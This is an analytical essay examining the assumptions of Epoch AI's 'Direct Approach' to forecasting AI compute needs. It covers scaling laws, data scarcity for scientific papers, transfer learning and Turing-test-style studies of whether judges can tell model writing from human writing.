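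A pass rate can't replace the loss in the Direct Approach's formula, because it doesn't measure how closely the model resembles a human. Suppose a model and a group of mathematicians each solve 65 percent of a set of problems. A judge might recognise the model's solutions from the first sentence or might never tell them from the mathematicians', and the pass rates would be the same. Khatri's team also trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, so the model was free to find solutions that no person would write.

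There is a more direct use for these curves. If a task has a reliable score, a forecaster can skip the judge and ask how much compute is needed to reach the human pass rate H. Rearranging the formula gives

C = C_mid · ((H − R₀)/(A − H))^(1/B)

This works only if H is below A. With A = 0.645, that model and method could not reach 70 percent with any amount of compute, although a better method or a larger model might reach it easily. The calculation also needs a score that captures the whole task, which is much harder to produce for a research project than for a mathematics problem whose answer is easy to check.

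### Which laws the method could use

A study would need four things to give the Direct Approach a ceiling for scientific work: a fitted curve for the cross-entropy loss, an estimate of that loss's floor, data from human experts, and a task of known length. The table compares the main studies on these points.

| Study | Quantity measured | Floor or limit | Source of the examples | Length of the task |
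|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, photographs | Cross-entropy loss | Yes | Cameras | One image |
| Henighan and colleagues, mathematics | Cross-entropy loss | Yes, but the true value is zero | A program | One answer |
| Luo and colleagues, code | Cross-entropy loss | Yes, but doubtful | Programmers | No agreed length |
| *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* | Cross-entropy loss | No | Evolution | One protein |
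| Zholus and colleagues | Absolute error | Yes | Recordings of robots | One robot task |
| *The Curse of Precision* | Failure rate | No | Scripts and a trained program | One attempt |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate | Yes, but it depends on the method | The model's own attempts | One problem |

None of them meets every condition. Code comes closest, because skilled people wrote it and the loss is of the right kind. Driving is also promising, because human drivers produce the data and a journey has a natural length. A scaling law for how well models predict drivers' decisions could test the method, if the loss came from probabilities and had a reliable floor. Researchers could then compare the result with the compute that successful driving systems used. This would not give a ceiling for science, but it would show whether the method's ceilings hold where people can check them.

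This evidence supports Barnett's optimism. Researchers have found regular scaling curves for photographs, video, proteins, robots and reinforcement learning, often with very different models and measures. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a law first developed for language models trained on repeated text also closely predicted a robot model's loss. Scientific papers are text, so a company that trained a family of models on them would very probably find a smooth law too.

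Until someone does this, the constants remain unknown. The law may not be a simple power law, since some of the curves above are not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws as empirical patterns that may break down beyond the range observed so far.

Researchers may be able to learn something about the constants without training a large family of models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistics of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and the losses of trained models were consistent with it. Researchers could measure the same two statistics on a collection of papers.

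The prediction covers only the exponent for data, so the coefficients and the exponent for model size would still have to come from training runs. The predicted value, 0.141, is about half the 0.285 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for web text, and the corpora and experiments differ too much to say why. The gap matters because combining 0.141 with Hoffmann's exponent for model size gives a compute exponent of 0.10, which would put the ceiling for a 5,600-token paper near 10^35 FLOP if the reducible loss at 10^22 FLOP stayed the same.

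## Scarce training text and transfer from internet data

A scaling law for scientific papers would supply the missing constants, but a developer would still need enough papers to train on. In the worked example, a model that passes for a human over 5,600 tokens trains on 1.6 × 10^16 tokens. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token only once and that all the tokens come from the same source as the text it has to imitate.

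### How much text exists

Epoch AI's average paper length, 5,600 tokens, comes from a set of 120 million papers, which together contain about 6.7 × 10^11 tokens. The example needs about 24,000 times as many. Other papers, books and theses would add to the total, but hardly by four orders of magnitude. The constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues lower the requirement to 2.9 × 10^14 tokens, which is still about 430 times as many as the 120 million papers contain.

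Public text of all kinds is far more plentiful. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated the total at about 3 × 10^14 tokens, which is roughly what the refitted law requires and about one fiftieth of what the original law requires. New writing will not help much. According to *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute developers use for training grows fourfold each year. At 3 percent a year, a tenfold increase in text takes 78 years.

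In the 2023 essay for Epoch AI, Barnett expected developers to run short of compute before they ran short of data in general. If they split compute optimally between model size and training data, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only about ten times as much text. But Barnett thought a shortage was more likely for tasks that require scarce, high-quality data, which may include scientific research.

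### Repeating the same text

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the web collection C4. Some models saw their text once and others up to 1,500 times. The team then replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens:

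D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Under this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes 10.5 times, and 40 passes 14.9 times. Unlimited repetition is worth only 16 times.

In one comparison, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.5 percent higher than a model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens. This difference is negligible for most purposes, but it is about 0.01 nats, which is half of the reducible loss that the 5,600-token target allows.

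Even if repeated without limit, the 120 million papers would provide only about 1.1 × 10^13 effective tokens. If papers follow the original law for web text, the shortage of data alone leaves a reducible loss of 0.092 nats, more than four times the target. With the usual slowdown of 53, a judge would recognise the model's writing after about 1,300 tokens, no matter how large the model was or how long it trained. The refitted law gives 0.035 nats and about 3,400 tokens. Under either law, no amount of compute reaches the target with these papers alone, so the Direct Approach gives no finite ceiling on the compute needed.

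Galactica, a family of models from 2022, was trained on 106 billion unique tokens of mostly scientific text, about a sixth of the amount in the 120 million papers. Its developers stopped after 4.25 passes because the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues think this was too early, because their own models showed similar bumps and then kept improving. Their law suggests that the largest Galactica model should have had about 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion and made nearly 13 passes. They caution that these numbers are approximate because they fitted the law to web pages.

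### Better use of a fixed supply

Better training methods can extract more from the same text. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but assumed unlimited compute. With the standard recipe of more passes and larger models, the loss got no lower than 3.75 because the models began to overfit, matching their training text more closely but predicting new text less well. Making weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times stronger fixed this, and the loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43.

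Combining the predictions of many separately trained models worked better still. The estimated lowest achievable loss was 3.34 with an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, and 3.17 if the size of the models could also grow without limit. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

All three floors come from the same 200 million tokens, so they can't all be the entropy of the text. None of them is close to it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text, the floors fell to between 1.89 and 1.96. More text could therefore remove about 1.5 of the 3.43 nats that seemed irreducible when only model size increased. A forecaster who trained ever larger models on a small collection of papers could also mistake the floor for the entropy of the text, and would then greatly overestimate how well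 the models imitated scientists. Even the estimate for a single recipe varied by up to 0.02 nats when the team changed the random seed, which is nearly the whole target.

If the fivefold gain applied on top of the sixteenfold gain from repetition, the 120 million papers would be equivalent to about 5.6 × 10^13 tokens. This assumption is generous because the standard recipe already includes some repetition. The total is 290 times less than the original law requires but only about five times less than the refitted one does.

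Repeating text may also help less at this scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens. They found that the limit on the value of repeated text falls as models and datasets grow, rather than staying constant like the 16 above. Extrapolated to 6.7 × 10^11 unique tokens, their fitted law implies that unlimited repetition would less than double the effective amount of text. That extrapolation covers a twentyfold increase in data and a far larger increase in model size, so the true limit could be quite different.

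### Text written by models

Developers can also have a language model write new training text. Barnett suggested in 2023 that this might provide an almost unlimited supply. Qin and colleagues tested one method, in which a small model rewrote each document up to 16 times in styles such as questions and tables. This helped very small models more than repeating the original documents did. But the benefit shrank quickly as models got larger, and their scaling law predicts that the method becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. They didn't train models that large, and improved rewriting might work better.

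Other results are more encouraging. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which a training mix with about 30 percent rewritten text made training five to ten times faster. Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on text generated by a group of eight models, and the small model kept 83 percent of the group's advantage.

A faster run saves compute, but it may not reach a lower final loss. The Direct Approach also requires the model to match human authors, and text from another model has that model's habits. If a developer trains on a lot of it, some of those habits may carry over, and a judge could use them to tell the new model's text from human writing. Synthetic text may still be very useful for building a system that does science well in its own style.

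### Training on plentiful text first

Developers seldom train only on scarce text. They first train a model on a large general collection (pre-training), then continue training it on the text they care about (fine-tuning). Transfer is the improvement on the fine-tuning text that comes from pre-training.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this gain for models that moved from English text to Python code. They expressed it as effective data transferred, D_T, which is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pre-training. When Python was scarce, the gain followed a power law:

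D_T = k · D_F^a · N^b

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and k, a and b are fitted constants. Pre-training had the same effect as multiplying the amount of Python data. Models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of Python eventually stopped improving as they got larger, while pre-trained models kept improving, though more slowly.

That formula leaves out the amount of pre-training, so it can't tell a forecaster how much unlimited pre-training would achieve. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used one that can:

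L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

- p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the number of fine-tuning tokens.
- A · p^(−α) is the part of the loss that more pre-training can remove.
- G is the transfer gap, the part that remains after unlimited pre-training.
- f^(−β) is the factor by which fine-tuning shrinks both parts.
- E is the irreducible loss of the target text.

The constants A, α and β differ from those in the Chinchilla law. With unlimited pre-training, the reducible loss is G · f^(−β), and only more target text can lower it. In the formula, a larger gap G means pre-training helps less, although Barnett loosely defines the gap as the maximum theoretical benefit of pre-training.

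### Barnett's measurements of the gap

Barnett used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a broad text collection. Its developers had saved copies throughout training. Barnett took 15 of these, from 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens into pre-training, and fine-tuned each one on ten different amounts of text from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs.

The table gives the fitted values, with Barnett's 95 percent intervals for the gap. The last column shows how much fine-tuning text, calculated from these values, would bring the reducible loss down to 0.0218 nats per token after unlimited pre-training.

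| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Exponent β | Tokens needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 (0.00 to 0.17) | 0.059 | 9 × 10^14 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 (0.52 to 0.60) | 0.228 | 1 × 10^6 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 (0.44 to 0.86) | 0.159 | 1 × 10^9 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 (0.95 to 1.98) | 0.126 | 1 × 10^14 |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional world | 2.570 (2.34 to 3.05) | 0.123 | 7 × 10^16 |

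The largest gap is about 15 times the smallest. At the end of Pythia's training, unlimited further pre-training could have removed about 20 percent of the remaining reducible loss on mathematics papers, but only 2 percent on the fictional encyclopedia. GPT-3.5 wrote the encyclopedia for the experiment, so its facts appeared nowhere in the Pile.

The gap can be small even when two kinds of data are dissimilar. Barnett was surprised that the cat genome had a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, and suggested that DNA has little structure for a model to learn. The gap would be close to zero on random digits, because a model would only have to learn that the digits are random.

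The gap is also a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning text a task needs. Mathematics papers have the smallest gap, but they need nearly a million times as much text as the emails because their loss falls slowly with more fine-tuning. The figures in the last column are far too uncertain to use as forecasts, because Barnett's largest fine-tuning set had only 1,100 tokens.

The experiments had other limits. They used passages of 256 tokens, so they could not measure consistency over a whole paper. They tested one model size, and Barnett speculates that the gap may shrink in larger models. The irreducible loss, E, was also hard to determine. On the fictional encyclopedia, a version of the formula without E predicted the held-out runs just as well. For mathematics papers, the interval for E is 1.72 to 1.89 nats, almost eight times as wide as the target.

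### Predicting one loss from another

The Direct Approach has web-text laws but lacks one for science, so a way to convert between them would be useful. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets. They paired models that had the same size and amount of data but had learned from different datasets, and found that

L₁ − E₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

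L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves were good predictors of the losses of six models trained with 20 times the compute.

This result supports Barnett's claim that different kinds of data have similar exponents. To convert a web-text law into a law for another dataset, a forecaster multiplies the compute exponent by κ, which ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 across all pairs of datasets. Multiplying the original web-text exponent by these values gives 0.135 to 0.173, which is almost exactly the range where an error in the exponent changes the ceiling by less than a factor of ten. The coefficient K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

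One of the six datasets, ProofPile 2, mixes scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. It is the closest to scientific writing of the datasets for which these experiments provide a complete scaling law. The table uses the team's Chinchilla-style fits to calculate what a model would need to reach 0.0218 nats on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Irreducible loss (nats) | Compute exponent γ | Compute needed (FLOP) | Training tokens needed |
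|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | 0.21 | 1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| ProofPile 2 (science and mathematics) | 1.33 | 0.23 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^12 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^12 |

By these fits, the scientific and mathematical mixture needs about 45 times less compute than web text. Barnett had proposed adding two orders of magnitude because scientific text might be harder, but this comparison suggests the opposite. The shortage of papers also looks much less serious. The mixture needs about eight times as many tokens as the 120 million papers contain, and by Muennighoff's formula a developer could make up the difference with about 11 passes over them.

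These ceilings are probably too low for whole papers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained on passages of 512 tokens, so their losses don't include errors that appear only over longer stretches. Their fits come from runs of at most 5 × 10^19 FLOP, so reaching the target means extrapolating by nearly five orders of magnitude. Even for web text, their ceiling is more than two orders of magnitude below the refitted Chinchilla ceiling, a larger gap than the one between web text and ProofPile 2 in their own study.

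The conversion saves a lot of work. Only eight small models trained on a new dataset, plus a full set trained on another, yielded a law that fitted almost as well as one based on all 88 models. A laboratory could therefore get a first law for full-length papers fairly cheaply by training a few small models on papers and a larger set on web text with the same long context.

### Where the prediction breaks down

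The relation above compares two models, each tested on the text it was trained on. Results are less favourable for transfer, which is how well a model trained on one kind of text predicts another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that as models improved on web text containing little or no code, their gains on code shrank. In extrapolations to unlimited scale, loss on the target text often levelled off well above what training directly on that text could reach.

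The training data can therefore change the floor. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the estimated floor was 2.08 nats for models trained on the web collection FineWeb, 2.39 for ProofPile 2 and 2.48 for code. The spread of 0.40 nats is about 18 times the target. If a model trained mostly on web pages has a similar excess on scientific papers, the ceiling would be too low, for the same reason as with the models trained on GitHub and tested on private code.

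Exponents also changed more in these tests. For models trained on educational web pages and tested on science and mathematics exam questions, κ was 0.53, so halving the reducible loss on the web pages removes only about 31 percent of the reducible loss on the questions. If the original web-text exponent applied to the training loss, the exponent for the questions would be only 0.081. The loss-to-loss method's predictions of the large models' losses on these questions were off by 6.4 percent on average, slightly worse than extrapolating from compute.

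In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved models to study what shifts such curves. Changing the training data shifted them substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile had a visible effect. Changing the model's size or switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, made little difference. A curve measured today might therefore still hold after a change of architecture, which is useful for long-range forecasts, but it would not hold after a change of training data, which AI companies revise often.

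Related work in other fields also fits separate constants for each target. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), a study of models that read heart signals, does so for every dataset it tests, using the same kind of curve as Brandfonbrener's team. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) goes further and gives each ordered pair of domains its own transfer term, so learning from A may help with B more than learning from B helps with A. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a procedure for predicting the exponent and floor of a new domain without training on it. The procedure requires the new data to be a known transformation of the old, and nobody has a formula that turns web pages into scientific papers.

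### Whether intellectual tasks are close together

Barnett had argued in the 2023 essay for Epoch AI that the gaps between intellectual tasks were probably not prohibitive. GPT-4 had matched or beaten the best earlier systems on a wide variety of language tasks with little task-specific training, which Barnett would not have expected if the gaps were large. On this view, compute would be a more important limit than data for most work that people can do on a computer. Barnett made an exception for robotics, where the gap between simulation and reality might be large, and accepted that a few essential tasks might have to wait for scarce data. But Barnett thought a delay of 30 years or more was unlikely, given how quickly language models were improving.

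The later evidence partly supports this. The gap for mathematics papers may be zero, and OpenAI's recent models have solved open problems in mathematics, although reinforcement learning also contributed to their abilities. Training on one kind of text can help with another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could be as useful as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only natural language.

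In Barnett's data, however, the gap for the statistics textbook is about eight times the gap for the mathematics papers, although both are technical writing. The Pile contains many papers from arXiv, the preprint server that supplied the mathematics papers. The small gap for those papers therefore shows that a model can transfer from older papers to newer ones, but it may be weak evidence of transfer from ordinary web pages. Barnett wrote that the data were too limited for firm claims about how hard tasks are to automate.

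GPT-4's success is also weaker evidence for the Direct Approach than for automation in general, because a model can score well on a test without reaching a reducible loss of 0.02 nats. A lower loss does not guarantee better work either. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) describes an earlier study in which more pre-training lowered the loss on translations but did not consistently improve the translations.

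Another problem with using total loss to track progress in science is that the average could keep falling because models get better at predicting recipes and sports reports. AI companies have probably already trained on most of the papers they can obtain, so much of the text they add in future may have little to do with research. Suppose papers make up 1 percent of the test text and have a reducible loss of 0.5 nats per token. They add only 0.005 nats to the average, so the average could reach the 0.0218-nat target while a judge still needed only about 240 tokens to recognise a generated paper.

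Transfer makes this extreme case unlikely, since a model that gets better at English, logic or code will usually get somewhat better at predicting papers. But the diminishing returns from web text to code show that such gains can fade. A company can check for this by separately measuring the model's loss on papers published after its training data was collected.

### An estimate without a ceiling

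Transfer gives a ceiling only if some finite amount of pre-training brings the reducible loss on the target text below 0.0218 nats. Under Barnett's formula, this requires G · f^(−β) to be below 0.0218. With the central values for mathematics papers, fine-tuning on all 6.7 × 10^11 tokens in the scientific literature would leave 0.033 nats even after unlimited pre-training. The model could then pass for a human over about 3,700 tokens, but not over a full paper.

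If the gap is zero, which Barnett's interval allows, enough pre-training would reach the target. But at the unfavourable ends of the intervals for G and β, the loss stays at 0.060 nats however much compute the developer uses. An upper bound on the compute needed has to allow for that case, so these intervals give no finite upper bound.

Even the form of the law is uncertain. In Barnett's formula, fine-tuning reduces the transfer gap, and pre-training does not change E, the floor of the loss. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) studies models that learn French after English and Arabic. It considers a formula in which more pre-training also lowers the floor. The two formulas can give similar predictions over the range of an experiment but very different ones for unlimited pre-training.

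Forecasters can therefore use transfer to estimate the compute needed for a task with little data, but they cannot yet use it to set an upper bound. The estimate could improve quickly because the measurements take little compute. Barnett's 750 runs used less than 5 × 10^16 FLOP in total, under a millionth of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. Repeating them with larger models, complete papers and millions of fine-tuning tokens would show whether the gap shrinks with model size, as Barnett suspects. If it shrinks to nearly zero across many sciences, the shortage of papers would matter much less, and forecasters could again treat compute as the main limit.

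## Whether a convincing research paper shows the ability to do research

Suppose a developer had a scaling law for scientific papers and enough text to train on. Passing the judge's test would show that a model has the ability to do research only if fooling the judge takes real scientific skill and writing papers is a fair substitute for the work behind them.

### What the judge must be able to notice

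Barnett and Besiroglu use software to illustrate their premise that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from human work. If a model writes long, original programs that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant way, including whether they compile and run, then it has learned to program, at least in a functional sense. If its programs crashed more often than human ones, for example, a judge could tell them apart.

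An AI could be an excellent scientist and still fail the judge's test. It would fail immediately, for example, if it signed every paper with its own name.

A convincing paper is better evidence of research ability when the judge is harder to fool. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be arbitrarily strong, with tools and unlimited time. Such a judge would rerun the analysis and check every proof, so a model would need real skill to pass. But their forecast uses a human judge who needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one. With the original Chinchilla constants, getting a 5,600-token paper past this judge takes about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with about 6 × 10^41 for an ideal judge. Using the weaker judge lowers the ceiling on the compute needed, but it also makes passing weaker evidence of competence.

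### Fatal errors and the average loss

A single wrong step can ruin a proof, but the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a paper are easy to predict. Suppose a proof depends on 20 steps that human authors always get right, and a model gives each correct step a probability of 90 percent. The model will get the whole proof right only 12 percent of the time. Yet those 20 steps add only 2.1 nats to the model's divergence from the human authors, or 0.0004 nats per token over a 5,600-token paper. The Direct Approach allows 0.0218 nats per token, nearly 60 times as much.

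A judge who checked the proof would find the mistake, so this does not refute the premise. The problem is using the loss to predict what the judge will notice. Developers measure the loss on text that people wrote, where the correct step always comes next, so giving wrong steps 10 percent of the probability adds only a little to a model's loss. When the model writes its own proof, it takes a wrong step one time in ten, and the judge can find the error. The Direct Approach uses the divergence on human text for both cases, which is a poor approximation for rare, serious errors.

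The example is a worst case, since a model with such a low overall loss might have learned to avoid most bad steps. A model that succeeds 12 percent of the time can still be very useful if something can check its work. With 20 independent attempts at this proof, it would get at least one right about 92 percent of the time. Computers can check formal proofs, including recent AI proofs of open problems, but they can't check most claims in biology this way.

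### How Epoch chose the two human inputs

The formula needs a length of text and a slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu estimated both by polling their colleagues at Epoch and averaging the answers, using an arithmetic or a geometric mean depending on which they thought more appropriate.

Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for the length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The staff started from the average paper length of 5,600 tokens, but their median is about 21,000, nearly four times as long. The slowdown has a median of 53.1 and an 80 percent interval of 6.6 to 433. Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input, because there was no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise a model's writing.

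These intervals give a wide range of ceilings. With a slowdown of 53 and the original constants, the two ends of the length interval give ceilings of about 4 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^40 FLOP. For a paper of 5,600 tokens, the two ends of the slowdown interval give ceilings of about 3 × 10^36 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The last figure is less compute than Liu estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Barnett also suggested estimating the slowdown from experience. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not over a short blog post, should choose a value of at least 10 but less than 50. One reader tried this with ChatGPT and got 25 to 75. These estimates are only a rough guide, because they are based on impressions of how well a model reasons, whereas the slowdown describes how well a judge detects differences.

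Convergence Analysis changed the two inputs in Epoch's online forecast to see how far the median date for transformative AI would move.

| Change to the inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown interval of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown interval of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Text ten times as long | 2057 |

The last row might represent a judge who reads ten papers instead of one. Convergence Analysis did not find any of these values wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest possible median was 2025. The forecast accounts for the fact that training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI, which leaves little room for earlier dates.

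A good measurement of the slowdown would be very valuable even if the right length remained a matter of opinion.

### Estimating the slowdown from a chat game

Liu made such an estimate from an online game described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). More than 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model, then guessed which it was. Players guessed correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games with a model.

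Liu's calculation has four steps:

- Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens per game.
- Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time, which Liu converts to odds of between 6 to 4 and 7 to 3. The logarithms of these odds are 0.41 and 0.85 nats.
- Dividing this evidence by the number of tokens gives about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token.
- GPT-4, one of the models in the game, would have a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token under the Chinchilla law if its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An ideal judge would gain that much evidence from each token, which is 5 to 14 times as much as the players gained.

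With a slowdown of 5 to 14, the ceiling for a 5,600-token paper is between about 2 × 10^34 and 2 × 10^37 FLOP, at least several thousand times higher than with Epoch's median.

The second step overstates what the players learned. It counts every game as evidence for the right answer, but at 60 percent accuracy, players guessed wrong in four games out of ten. If players ended every game equally confident, subtracting the evidence for wrong answers leaves an average of 0.08 nats per game instead of 0.41. At 70 percent accuracy, it leaves 0.34 instead of 0.85. The same calculation then gives a slowdown factor of about 12 to 85, a range that includes Epoch's 53.

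The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Jannai and colleagues gave each model a character to play, often with slang and spelling mistakes, and supplied some of them with local news and weather. Many human players pretended to be machines, which made people harder to recognise. GPT-4 was only one of several models used, and nobody has published the training compute of the others. The Chinchilla law also describes how well a model predicts web text, which may differ greatly from how well it imitates a stranger in a chat.

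The results also count against one version of the slowdown model. Barnett and Besiroglu treat a judge who gives all the evidence too little weight as equivalent to one who notices only part of it, but the two would perform very differently in a game that stops after two minutes. Underweighting all the evidence equally doesn't change which answer a judge favours, so the first judge would guess correctly as often as an ideal one, which by a rough calculation is about 95 percent of the time after 40 tokens from GPT-4. The players did much worse, so they must have missed or misread most of the evidence.

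### Judges who choose the machine

Later conversation tests gave results that no slowdown factor can explain. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. They analysed 1,023 of these games. Some models had instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise a weak imitation.

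| System | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The judges were right less than half the time when they had to tell GPT-4.5 with a persona from a human. They had a mistaken idea of how people write. Slowness can't explain the result, because a judge who gathers evidence for the right answer slowly would still be expected to be right at least half the time. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier test that suggests the same problem. People in that test chatted with one partner at a time and recognized real humans as human only 66 percent of the time.

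Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success at passing as human in short chats, without any further training. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although it would be very bad at predicting human text. The Direct Approach assumes that a lower loss makes a model harder to tell apart from a human, but in these chats the choice of persona mattered more than the quality of the model.

The judges mostly focused on things that have little to do with competence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo. Judges were more accurate when they said something bizarre or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few did. In tests with GPT-4 and with GPT-5, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also found that differences in language could predict which partner a judge would choose.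 Its analysis separates a judge's ability to tell the partners apart from any general bias towards one answer, and the slowdown factor has no term for that bias.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that tests like these are a very simple version of Turing's idea, and that people judge badly in them. The published version of Jones and Bergen's study included a replication with some conversations of up to 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*. Even 15 minutes of typed chat contains far less text than a paper.

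More text may not help readers tell human from generated writing as much as the Direct Approach assumes. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real social-media discussions from generated ones. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to identify, but length had no significant effect (p = 0.36). A real effect may have been too small for the study to detect, but the experiment found no clear sign that evidence builds up steadily with each token, which the Direct Approach relies on.

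Using language models as judges does not solve the problem either. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven models from around 2025 questioned hidden partners. The models correctly identified humans in 123 of 140 tests. They recognised other AIs in only 3 of 49 tests when the AIs had minimal instructions to act human, and in none when they had detailed personas. The models seem to have judged almost every partner to be human, so they cannot replace the ideal judge.

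### Expert readers and longer texts

Experienced readers do much better with finished articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Five of the readers often used language models for their own writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or written to sound more human.

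This suggests a fairly low slowdown. One mistake in 300 corresponds to about 5.7 nats of evidence. If an article had 1,000 tokens and the model's reducible loss was 0.14 nats per token, an ideal judge would gain about 140 nats from it, 25 times as much. With a slowdown of 25, the ceiling for a 5,600-token paper would be about 130 times higher than with Epoch's median slowdown.

The slowdown of 25 is for five readers voting together, so a single reader's would probably be higher. It is also based on a model's loss before its developer trains it to be a chatbot. That training gives chatbots a recognisable style, so their articles probably differ from human writing by more than 0.14 nats per token. An ideal judge would then gain more than 140 nats, and the readers' slowdown would be above 25.

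Experience with chatbots made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's study, but it was decisive here. The tasks were quite different. The chats were short and the most successful models were playing a character, while the articles gave readers many sentences of polished prose to examine. Scientific papers are more like the articles, and their reviewers are experts in the subject, though not necessarily in spotting AI text.

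None of these studies follows the design that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the slowdown. In their experiment, volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure who wrote it. The researchers would reward both speed and well-calibrated confidence, then compare the volunteers with an ideal judge. Repeating the experiment with different kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant.

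Liu points out that the ideal judge's score is hard to calculate because nobody knows the probability that a human would write a particular sentence. Liu proposes having volunteers distinguish between two language models instead, since researchers can calculate the models' probabilities exactly. The volunteers would pay a few cents of play money for each extra character and eventually bet on which model wrote the text. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) has already tested how well nine AI models can pass for one another, but it used models as the judges. Liu's version would need human judges, and for the Direct Approach they should be scientists reading scientific text.

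### Discoveries that earlier papers do not contain

Even someone who judges papers perfectly might misjudge whether a model can do research. A critic of Barnett's proposal argued that important new papers go beyond existing ones, and so do not come from the same distribution. The method might therefore measure only how well a model can rehash what is already known.

Barnett agreed that this was a good point, but replied that the aim was to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, rather than to copy its training data exactly. GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which Barnett took as a sign that language models learn the skills behind human writing.

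Poems are weak evidence that models can go beyond their training data, because a poem can be new without being correct. The recent AI proofs of open problems are much stronger evidence, although reinforcement learning contributed to them as well as imitation. Another reader proposed a more demanding test, in which a model is given only the information available to Newton before the laws of motion, to see whether it reaches equivalent insights.

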